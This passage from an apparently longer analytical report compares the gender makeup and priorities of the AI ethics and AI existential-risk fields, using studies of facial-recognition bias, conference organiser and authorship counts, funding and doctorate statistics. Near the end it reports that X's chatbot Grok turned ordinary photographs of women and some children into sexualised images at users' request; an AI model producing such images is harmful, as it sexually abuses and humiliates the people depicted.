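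Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The programs then made these errors:

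| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men, so IBM's program misclassified roughly 94 of the women and one of the men. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but differences between the countries' photographs might have caused some of the errors, because about 97% of the darker-skinned women were African politicians and most of the lighter-skinned people were European. When Buolamwini and Gebru analysed South Africa alone, where the parliament had both darker- and lighter-skinned members, darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates.

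Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31% of these women.

### The leaders and their institutes

Several of these women founded organisations. In 2016 Buolamwini started the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Noble wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), on racism and sexism in search results, and co-founded an internet research centre at UCLA. Gebru co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, with Rediet Abebe. Mitchell built up Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Gebru. She was also first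 author of a 2019 proposal for "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups.

Gebru's time at Google ended in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender, Mitchell and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models caused substantial environmental harm, absorbed bias from their training text and produced fluent language that readers could mistake for understanding. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions for complying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

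Gebru says that Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that she resigned. Both sides agree that she had offered to leave under certain conditions, but they disagree about whether that was a resignation. Dean also said that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her supporters answered that Google did not normally review papers so strictly. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021.

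### Who organised the field

*Computer Science Communities* (2021) quotes the researcher Susan Leavy as saying that the leading thinkers on bias in AI are "primarily female". The conference that became the field's main venue offers a better test of that claim than a list of famous women, which leaves out the men. The conference's organisers are on record whether or not they became famous.

That conference began as a workshop in December 2014, organised by Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, both men. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they presented it as a response to a White House report on discrimination by automated systems. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had left her job in 2011 to work on these questions, attended. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe, she credited Hardt and Barocas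 with bringing together people from law, computer science and policy.

Women had worked on the subject long before that. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, and Cynthia Dwork was first author of *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), an early mathematical treatment of fairness that Hardt co-wrote. The field had founders of both sexes, and writers mention different ones depending on whether they start its history with a book, a theorem or a workshop.

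According to *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), the workshops became a stand-alone conference in 2018. It is now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The first two committee lists on FAccT's website allow a new count of the women among its organisers, with gender inferred from first names and public information.

| Role | Women in 2018 | Women in 2019 |
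| --- | --- | --- |
| General chairs | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Programme chairs | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Track chairs | 4 of 15 | 10 of 23 |
| All three roles | 5 of 18 (28%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |

The 2018 programme committee, which reviewed submissions, had 14 women among its 46 members (30%). By 2019 women held 48% of the senior posts and three of the seven seats on FAccT's executive committee, including Gebru's. These groups are small enough that chance could easily explain the rise. Still, 48% is far higher than the share of women in almost every count of existential-risk researchers, and these women were running the field's main conference.

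Both keynote speakers at the first conference were women, according to PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). They were Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist who had shown that online ads suggesting an arrest record appeared more often beside names common among Black Americans, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar of discrimination.

### Who wrote the papers

By one estimate, women were a minority of authors at AI ethics conferences but a larger share than at traditional computer-science conferences. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared 381 papers from 2018 to 2020 at two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with 14,179 papers from ten large traditional conferences. Acuna and Liang trained a language model to guess gender from names and estimated that men were 67.6% of authors at the ethics conferences and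 78.8% at the others. If everyone else was a woman, women made up 32% and 21% of authors.

The eleven-point difference is nearly four times its standard error, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Classifying names by gender is a bigger problem, because Chinese names are among the hardest for software to classify, and authors in China accounted for 19% of authorships at the computer-science conferences and almost none at the ethics ones. The model would have exaggerated the gap if it tended to label uncertain cases as male, and understated it if it labelled them at random.

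Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, avoided this problem by looking up the pronouns that researchers or their institutions used. He searched the main archive of natural language processing research for 15 keywords and took the 50 highest-ranked authors for each, a method that favours people who publish often and recently. Women made up an average of 34% of these authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and 18% for the other twelve keywords, such as machine translation and speech recognition. The 34% figure is based on 150 people, so its margin of error is about eight points.

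Women were therefore about a third of AI ethics authors by two different methods, both across the field and among its more productive researchers. The contrast with existential risk depends on the group compared. Women were about 25% of authors in the published existential-risk literature and held 23% of the credits on GovAI's early papers, only seven to eleven points lower. They were 10% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, more than 20 points lower. The two fields differed most among their most prominent people, where women ran AI ethics institutes and conferences while the most cited figures in existential risk were all men.

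A similar gap between leading figures and everyone else appears with race. *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse's year-long study of the experiences of people of colour at three AI ethics conferences, concluded that they had largely set the field's research agenda but were still under-represented among attendees. Acuna and Liang estimated that 3.4% of authors at ethics conferences were Black, against 2.7% at the computer-science conferences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buolamwini, Gebru, Noble and Raji are all Black women, so the field's most famous members are far from representative of the people who attend its conferences.

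### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp is the usual evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't work together. It comes from a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers, with a link between any two who had co-written one. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stayed within the camp.

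These three percentages fit together exactly if every author belonged to one of two camps. But half of the authors in the network had used both vocabularies, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each of them to the nearer camp. With only two camps, about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined a researcher from each camp. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about 49 would have joined a researcher from each. The separation is large, but the 83.1% figure doesn't show the authors who used both vocabularies as a separate group.

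Other results in the study are less striking when compared with their random baselines. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random. Most of that concentration therefore reflects the network as a whole, where a few people have a great many co-authors. Similarly, 16.9% of pairs of authors from opposite camps could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

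Roytburg and Miller did not measure gender, so their study can't show that the divide runs between men and women. Men are probably the majority in both camps, since women are only about a third of authors at ethics venues. The papers they studied date from 2020 to 2025, so they can't show whether the camps were already this far apart when the institutes were founding the field of existential risk.

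### Whose warnings people heard

The contrast in leadership became a public argument in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter's first citation was to *Stochastic Parrots*, but Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major rejected the letter, saying it promoted hype about imagined future systems and neglected the harm companies were already doing. Roytburg and Miller cite the broad support for a moratorium as common ground between the two communities, but that is hard to reconcile with the four co-authors' response.

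In May Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google and warned that AI might take over from people. When CNN asked whether he should have supported Gebru in 2020, he said that her concerns were less existentially serious than his. Whittaker criticized him for not speaking up when women at Google were risking their careers. In her August *Rolling Stone* article, *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, Lorena O'Neil argued that Gebru, Buolamwini, Noble and others had spent years warning about harms to real people, and that the press and politicians took notice only when famous men began to talk about extinction.

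A related objection is that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from present harms, which fall mainly on marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument".

People worried about extinction had several replies. Hinton argued that extinction would be more severe than present harms, since nobody could undo it and it would also kill the people whom biased systems harm now. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, said that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. Another reply is that being a man was not enough to get such warnings taken seriously, since Yudkowsky had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, mostly to an audience of enthusiasts. The warnings that made headlines in 2023 came from some of the most celebrated scientists in computing,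 just after ChatGPT had made the subject vivid.

Women's warnings did receive attention, so the complaint that they were "passed over" is too strong if it means that nobody noticed them. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford, listed Google's "dismissal" of Gebru (as her side describes it) among the five most-covered news topics on AI ethics in 2020. Another was IBM's exit from the facial-recognition business. IBM was one of the three companies studied in *Gender Shades*, all of which had improved their software within about a year of the study. But critics who wanted binding rules could fairly say that news coverage and better software were not what they had asked for, and that Google had parted with both leaders of its ethics team.

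It is harder to tell whether gender explains the difference in attention. Hinton differed from Gebru in sex, race, seniority, fame and the kind of danger he described, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. A better test would compare coverage of men and women of similar standing who gave the same warning. Both sides include people who could be part of such a comparison. Katja Grace and Ajeya Cotra have written about catastrophic risk from AI for years, and Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded the institute that published the pause letter. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and an early FAccT track chair, criticised that letter on much the same grounds as Gebru.

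### Shared roots in computing

Both fields drew heavily on computing, which makes the difference in their leadership informative. In Acuna and Liang's data, computer science or AI was the main subject of 70% of authors at the ethics conferences, and a quarter of those authors also published at the traditional ones. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference, and 75% of respondents claimed expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is consistent with Acuna and Liang's larger count.

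If a field's parent discipline determined who became prominent in it, the two fields should have had more similar leaders, because both drew heavily on computing. This inference is not conclusive, because they also drew on different disciplines. In the same survey, 39% claimed expertise in the humanities, social sciences or arts (some also claimed expertise in computing), whereas the Future of Humanity Institute recruited from philosophy and mathematics as well as computing. A field that takes in more sociologists and lawyers will probably take in more women.

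Tint's comparison avoids much of that difficulty, since all 750 of his researchers published on language processing, and women were still almost twice as common among those working on fairness. Tint suggests that women more often choose the subject because bias affects them, and that they also find a better welcome and more role models there. His count can't show how much each explanation contributes. If interest explains most of the gap, a field with a different subject, such as existential risk, could be equally welcoming and still attract few women. But if the welcome explains most of it, the early institutes could have recruited more women without changing what they studied.

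## The argument that a male field neglected certain harms

Critics of the early field reason roughly as follows:

1. People notice harms that they, or people close to them, have suffered or could easily suffer.
2. The field's founders were mostly men, and mostly white and well-off.
3. They therefore ranked possible extinction above harms already happening to other people, such as discrimination by software, sexualised deepfakes and the exploitation of low-paid data workers.
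4. Rich donors agreed with them, and the money gave that ranking influence over governments and companies.

None of the best-known critics sets out the argument in quite this form, and they disagree about what was wrong with the founders.

### What the critics themselves say

Kate Crawford comes closest to making this argument in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times essay of June 2016. She called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were already building into software. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial apex predator, but that people who already faced bias were under threat now. She doesn't try to separate gender from race and wealth in that passage. She was also describing only the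 loudest voices, such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, a much smaller group than the researchers on the institutes' staff lists.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the disputes between the two camps, cites a blunter version of the argument, which holds that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first.

Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Their main target is a set of values they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (the view that humans should explore becoming more than human), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do today). They argue that few people hold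 all three views, and that it is risky to base the study of extinction on them alone. They also call the field unrepresentative in nine respects, including gender, income, religion and nationality.

They also complain of a different kind of neglect than Crawford does. They think researchers put speculative dangers such as AI ahead of climate change, for which there is far more data. They say little about discrimination by software, so their paper is a poor source for the claim that the field ignored sexism.

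Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) about the ideologies behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, the rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its sexism, racism, xenophobia, classism and ableism remain widespread among people building AGI. According to Anuja Jaiswal (2025), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also argue that companies use talk of existential risk to avoid answering for harm to workers and users.

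The TESCREAL paper's charge is about ideology, and it would apply equally to a woman who accepted the ideology. It also lumps together people who want to build AGI and people who want to stop it. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even if the paper's history is right, an idea's origins can't show what its current supporters think about women. Only the paper's quotations from leading figures bear on that, and they are evidence about the people quoted.

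The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023) came out of a workshop that FHI and CSER held in May of that year. Gideon Futerman, who made the staff counts described earlier, was its principal author. The signatories wanted more methods, more disciplines and less power concentrated in a few funders, mainly because they considered the evidence on existential risk too thin to justify relying on one approach. They mentioned gender once, in a list of six kinds of diversity. Going by first names, at least four of the 18 signatories were women and at least 12 were men, which is about the same balance as in the field as a whole.

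One commenter on the EA Forum replied that every appeal to diversity he had seen there was an attempt to fold effective altruism into left-wing politics. He argued that if differences were a strength, the signatories would also want more Trump supporters. Futerman denied that the statement had any such aim. The perspectives the signatories most wanted to add included those of non-Western ethics, people from outside the United States and Northern Europe, and disciplines such as anthropology and political science. They did not emphasize gender as much.

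Of these critics, only Crawford makes men central to her argument, and she is writing specifically about rich white men. People who cite all four works as evidence that a male field neglected women's problems are combining several different complaints.

### Experience and what people notice

Feminist standpoint theory, which developed from Marxist and feminist thought in the 1970s, is a philosophical account of how social position might affect what researchers see. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, its supporters make three main claims: that knowledge depends on a person's place in society, that marginalised people are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and that research, particularly on power, should begin with their lives.

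The encyclopedia gives an example from Terri Elliot in which one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. Anyone could have noticed the missing ramp, but the wheelchair user was bound to.

Research on a problem can benefit people outside the group that first raised it. Women's campaigns against domestic violence led researchers to study its causes, and that research later expanded to cover violence against children, older people and male partners.

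Standpoint theorists distinguish a perspective, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people achieve through critical reflection and shared political struggle. They therefore don't claim that women automatically understand sexism better than men do. Some think only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint. In *That's Above My Paygrade* (2024), Emily Tilton argues that men can achieve a feminist standpoint if they make the effort, and that denying this gives them an excuse to stay ignorant.

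If Tilton is right, the number of women in a field is only a rough guide to what its members will notice. A mostly male institute could have studied harms to women, and hiring more women wouldn't have guaranteed that it did. Critics can still say that a mostly male institute was less likely to study those harms.

The theory also supports the critics' argument about discrimination better than their argument about extinction. It offers a reason why comfortable people might overlook discrimination. But nobody has experienced extinction, so no group has learned from experience how likely it is. A woman who noticed a biased hiring program before her male colleagues did would have no similar advantage in judging whether a future AI might escape human control.

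### How far the founders' identity explains the choice

The evidence in the earlier sections supports the claim that most of the founders were men. The claim that they were well-off is mostly an inference from their surroundings. Cremer and Kemp point to the elite universities that housed the main centres and the billionaires who paid for much of the work. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male. Transhumanism influenced some of the founders, but most of the respondents never worked at the institutes, so the survey doesn't show how many of the institutes' staff were men.

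About a quarter of the founders of the five institutes were women, and several other women, such as Katja Grace and Jade Leung, did some of the field's early research. These women evidently thought the subject was worth their time, so its appeal can't have been limited to men.

However, people choose which field to join, which weakens this reply. A woman mainly worried about discrimination had little reason to apply to MIRI and good reason to go to the workshops that became FAccT. The women who did join already agreed with the field's priorities, so their views don't show what the field would have studied if half its founders had been women.

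### Ranking extinction first

As Hinton argued, extinction would also kill the people whom biased software harms now, so it is hardly a concern for men alone.

Crawford's point still holds despite this reply. Suppose a rich man and a poor woman both face a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the woman also faces a 20% chance of losing a job or a loan because of biased software. The catastrophe is equally bad for both of them, but the man faces almost no other AI risk. He may therefore rank extinction first without caring about it any more than she does.

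A better defence of the founders is that they gave their reasons. Bostrom's case, which Cremer and Kemp quote to criticise it, is based on the number of people who could live in the future. If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist, the expected number is 10⁵². Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³² lives in expectation. By this reasoning, no project that helps people alive today could compete. Bostrom stated this conclusion openly, and described even the great catastrophes of the past as "mere ripples" on the sea of life.

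He would have reached the same result if he had been a woman. Whether that result is right depends on the inputs and on whether people who might never exist should count. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, the same tiny reduction in risk saves less than a billionth of one life.

But the case for working to prevent extinction can be made without numbers like 10⁵⁴. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million living people in expectation, which would justify a great deal of work even for someone with no interest in the far future. The disagreement is then about whether the risk is large enough, and the work useful enough, to make such a reduction possible.

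Researchers also argued that the subject was neglected. Allan Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that AI could surpass humans in strategically important areas within decades, which might pose existential risks, and he called for urgent research (transcript on the EA Forum). He added in *AI Governance* (2018), his research agenda for GovAI, that scholars had so far paid the problem negligible attention. By that reasoning, a small institute should leave even an important topic alone if many others are studying it, though to outsiders this choice looks the same as indifference.

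Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute gave a less careful defence in a 2023 interview. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro quote him as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of any extinction risk, including asteroids, but it doesn't show how much effort to spend on a certain harm compared with a catastrophe that may never come.

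### Sound arguments and a skewed selection

It is a mistake to reject an argument because of who made it, as Cremer and Kemp accept. They write that one cannot tell whether a view is right or wrong from the fact that it is unrepresentative, and Cremer asked readers to treat her own work the same way. Small and privileged groups have sometimes been right when most people were wrong. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, argued that animals matter morally when few others took the idea seriously.

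The critics reasonably reply that the makeup of a group can bias which arguments get made. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 80 of them men, and each writes one paper about a danger they have thought of. Every paper could be correct, but the collection would still be lopsided if men and women tended to think of different dangers. Checking each paper for errors would not reveal the problem. The field could fix it by adding papers on the missing dangers, without retracting any existing ones.

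This reply also applies to AI ethics. If lawyers and social scientists in American universities tend to think of discrimination first, they may produce sound work but write too little about extinction.

Cremer and Kemp suggest that bias can also enter through estimates of the risk from AI, which depend heavily on speculation because nobody has data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They think such estimates will always reflect the researchers' preferences and imagination to some degree. That seems right, but the error could go in either direction. Men might overrate the danger because it resembles the science fiction they grew up with, or underrate it because they like technology.

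Critics also cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematics and computer simulations to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. Diversity in those models means differences in how people approach a problem. Two male engineers and a male anthropologist might add more of it than ten women with philosophy doctorates from Oxford. To apply the result to gender, critics have to show that men and women in this field approach its problems differently.

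### Money and influence

Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of those risks were existential. Musk had given $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, had backed a $25 million programme there. Not all of the money came from technology fortunes. GovAI listed the Leverhulme Trust, a long-established British research charity, among its early funders.

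These sums make it likely that donors' priorities shaped the field, but the funding may not have taken anything away from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's other large programmes included global health and farm animal welfare, so money it didn't spend on AI risk might have bought malaria nets and probably wouldn't have gone to research on biased software.

Money can also affect which criticisms people are willing to publish. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper from being published because they feared losing grants. She didn't know whether the fear was justified. Several funders, including staff at Open Philanthropy, replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and one offered to pay for more of it. Another commenter blamed the hostile reception on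 the paper itself, which he thought tried to cover too much and often made claims without arguing for them.

The funders' replies don't entirely remove the worry, because a researcher who expects to lose a grant may drop a topic the funder would have supported, and the funder will never know. But this mechanism depends on donors' opinions, and their gender is at most indirectly relevant.

Influence on policy is easier to show. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risk, and that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, cited the FHI philosopher Toby Ord. More recently, leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require extra precautions before a model is released. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Most don't set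 out similar criteria for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it.

### What safety researchers write about

Silva and Oduro also carried out the largest quantitative analysis of what the two fields study, using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the 4,226 ethics papers. None of the safety papers named Black communities.

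The gap between 11% and 78% is less informative than it looks. Silva and Oduro had instructed the models to classify a paper as ethics if its main subject was harm that AI causes to people and groups, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge a similar problem with their results on race, so they also looked at where papers were published. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% came from three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers. That result doesn't depend on the labels "safety" and "ethics", so it is better evidence that most of computing leaves the subject of race to specialists.

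Some of their other figures fit the critics' argument badly. Only 28 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding models' inner workings, testing them with attacks, or training them to behave as intended. Some of the researchers may have had extinction in mind, but they mostly published ordinary engineering research on existing models.

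Only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1.4%) were mainly about labour, including the people who label data for AI companies. The exploitation of these workers is a standard example of a present harm that existential-risk researchers ignored, but ethics researchers, who were expected to study such harms, have also paid it little attention.

The data also show no clear sign that safety research crowded out research on race. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers, while safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282. The share of ethics papers as a whole did fall at the machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2%. Ethics research might have grown faster everywhere if safety had not become so popular, but these data can't show that.

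Silva and Oduro studied race, not gender, and most of their safety papers appeared after 2022. They provide good evidence about the research the early field helped inspire, but much less about the early field itself.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a more specific test, because the victims have been overwhelmingly women and the harm appeared just as AI governance was becoming a field. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Samantha Cole reported on them in Motherboard that December. In 2018 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney circulated a paper on deepfakes that dealt with sexual abuse as well as threats to democracy and national security. Citron had already worked on online abuse of women for years. Also in 2018, someone made a fake pornographic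 video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who published an account of what it had done to her.

Researchers at the existential-risk institutes had anticipated the same technology. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a large collaboration that included FHI and CSER, appeared in February 2018, two months after Cole's article. It warned about realistic fabricated video, but its scenario involved state leaders appearing to make inflammatory remarks. The abstract of Dafoe's agenda, published that August, lists risks such as unemployment, inequality, totalitarianism and an arms race in AI. Unemployment and inequality are familiar problems, so Dafoe was not thinking only about extinction, but the list does not include sexual abuse.

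By 2019, Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, had found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. On the pornographic sites it examined, all the victims were women.

This is a strong example for the critics. Governance researchers foresaw the technology and worried about its effects on national leaders, but its main victims were women targeted for humiliation. Two of the people who did most to draw early attention to those victims were women.

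Even so, the example doesn't show that the researchers' gender was the reason. GovAI was still tiny in 2018 and had chosen to work on international politics and extreme risks. People with that focus would probably have thought of state leaders first, whatever their sex. Men also helped expose the problem. Chesney was Citron's co-author, and Henry Ajder was the lead author of Deeptrace's report. And the mostly female leadership of AI ethics doesn't seem to have made the subject a priority. Silva and Oduro sorted ethics papers into 20 topics based on earlier surveys of the harms AI can cause, and none is specifically about sexual abuse.

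The harm has since become much more common, because making a convincing fake no longer takes skill. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

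## The reply that the field mirrored the disciplines it drew on

Defenders of the early field often answer that its gender balance reflected that of the subjects its researchers had studied. Suppose an institute hires only mathematicians, from a pool that is 20% women, and ignores gender. Over many appointments, about 20% of its researchers will be women. This imbalance may look like discrimination to an outsider, even though the institute has treated every applicant alike. It couldn't have hired many more women without favouring them or recruiting from another subject.

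This argument requires only that the field recruited mainly from computer science, mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics, and that these subjects were mostly male at the career stage when people left them for existential-risk work. If both are true, the share of women in those subjects at that stage should roughly predict the share in the field. The argument doesn't assume that women are less interested in extinction or worse at thinking about it.

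### How male the source subjects were

The best American figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Its *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex* covers 2013 to 2023, and its *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex* gives a finer breakdown for 2024. For Britain, *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (Wagner, Rahal and Mills, 2026) uses first names to infer the gender of authors whose work universities submitted to the 2021 national research assessment.

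| Women's share | US doctorates, 2013 | US doctorates, 2024 | UK authorships, 2021 assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 16.1% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 18.4% | 21.2% | 6.9% |
| Mathematics | 20.7% | 27.0% | 16.2% |
| Philosophy | 31.2% | 36.5% | 25.1% |
| Economics | 35.2% | 35.9% | 20.4% |
| Political science | 41.5% | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| Law | no figure | 43.3% | 45.9% |
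| Public policy | 55.5% | 59.9% | no figure |

The 2013 figure for philosophy includes religious studies, the British figure for political science includes international relations, and the American figure for law covers only 97 doctorates. The British figure for physics looks too low, because Wagner and colleagues also found that women were 14.1% of the physicists credited with research that had benefits outside academia. The calculations below use 14.1%.

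Men were a clear majority in all five subjects that the reply mentions, on every measure. Women's shares are mostly lower in the British figures than in the American ones, probably because the American figures cover new PhDs, while the British authors include professors who trained decades ago.

Women's share of British philosophy falls sharply with career stage. *Women in Philosophy* (2021), an article on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported that women were 48% of undergraduates, that their share fell by 15 percentage points between the first degree and the PhD, and that 25% of professors were women. An institute hiring new PhDs would therefore have had a pool with about 33% women, and one hiring professors a pool with 25%. Comparing either institute with undergraduates would overstate how far it fell short of its hiring pool.

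Many early researchers trained well before 2013, so earlier figures are also relevant. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field of doctorate and sex* shows that women earned 15% of American computing doctorates in 1994 and 21% in 2004. Their share in mathematics and statistics together rose from 21% to 28% over the same decade. In Daily Nous' *Percent of U.S. Philosophy PhD Recipients Who Are Women* (2023), a guest author recalled concluding with Carolyn Dicey Jennings that women's share of philosophy doctorates had not changed between the 1990s and 2014.

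The figure for mathematics is also easy to get wrong. The WIA Report's *Academic Disciplines With Huge Gender Gaps in Doctoral Degree Awards* puts women's share of mathematics doctorates in 2014 at 28.5%, which matches the official count for mathematics and statistics combined. Women earned only 22% of doctorates in mathematics alone that year, and this is the better comparison because few of the early institutes' mathematicians were statisticians.

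### Women in AI research

Estimates for AI itself range from under 14% to about 27%, mostly because they cover different people.

The highest figure comes from Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2021), in *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem*. They searched a bibliographic database for publications from 2000 to 2019 that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning, and found 114,371 authors whose gender their software could infer, of whom 30,448 (27%) were women. In a sample that the team checked by hand, the software was right about 94% of women and 98% of men. Correcting for those error rates leaves the share at 27%. The search probably also included many doctors, biologists and others who used machine learning as a tool, so the figure describes a much wider group than AI specialists.

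*Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered a more established group, the 78,066 people with AI-related Google Scholar profiles and at least 100 citations. Women were 18% of those whose gender the team could classify. Their share was 27% in language processing, 16% in computer vision and 13% in robotics.

Ding and colleagues classified a name only if it belonged to one gender more than 95% of the time, which left out half the researchers, including many with East Asian and Indian names. If women made up between 10% and 25% of the unclassified half, they would make up between 14% and 21% of the whole group. So 18% is a reasonable central estimate, but it's less precise than you would expect from a sample of 78,066.

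Other studies mostly support the lower figure. For *Computer Science Communities* (2021), Cheong, Leins and Coghlan collected up to 20,000 records published between 1969 and 2020 in each of nine branches of computing. Women held 10–20% of the author credits in AI and machine learning, and 20–30% in language processing, information systems and the study of how people use computers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Diversity Report* (2021) found that women made up under 19% of new PhDs in AI and computer science, a share that had changed little over the previous decade.

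Newer figures show no large improvement. Women earned 51 of the 295 American doctorates in AI in 2024 (17.3%), down from 20.4% in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' table for 2023, though chance could easily produce a difference of that size between two such small groups. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) examined 15,337 papers from the main language-processing conferences. Women were first author on 23.2% of them and last author, usually the senior one, on 21.7%. The share is lower still at the top of the profession. *Still a Man's World?*, a post about a study of 71 leading AI journals, reports that women hold 13.8% of more than 4,400 editorial positions.

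An institute that wanted established AI researchers was therefore choosing from a pool that was about 18% women, so 27% is too high a standard to judge it by.

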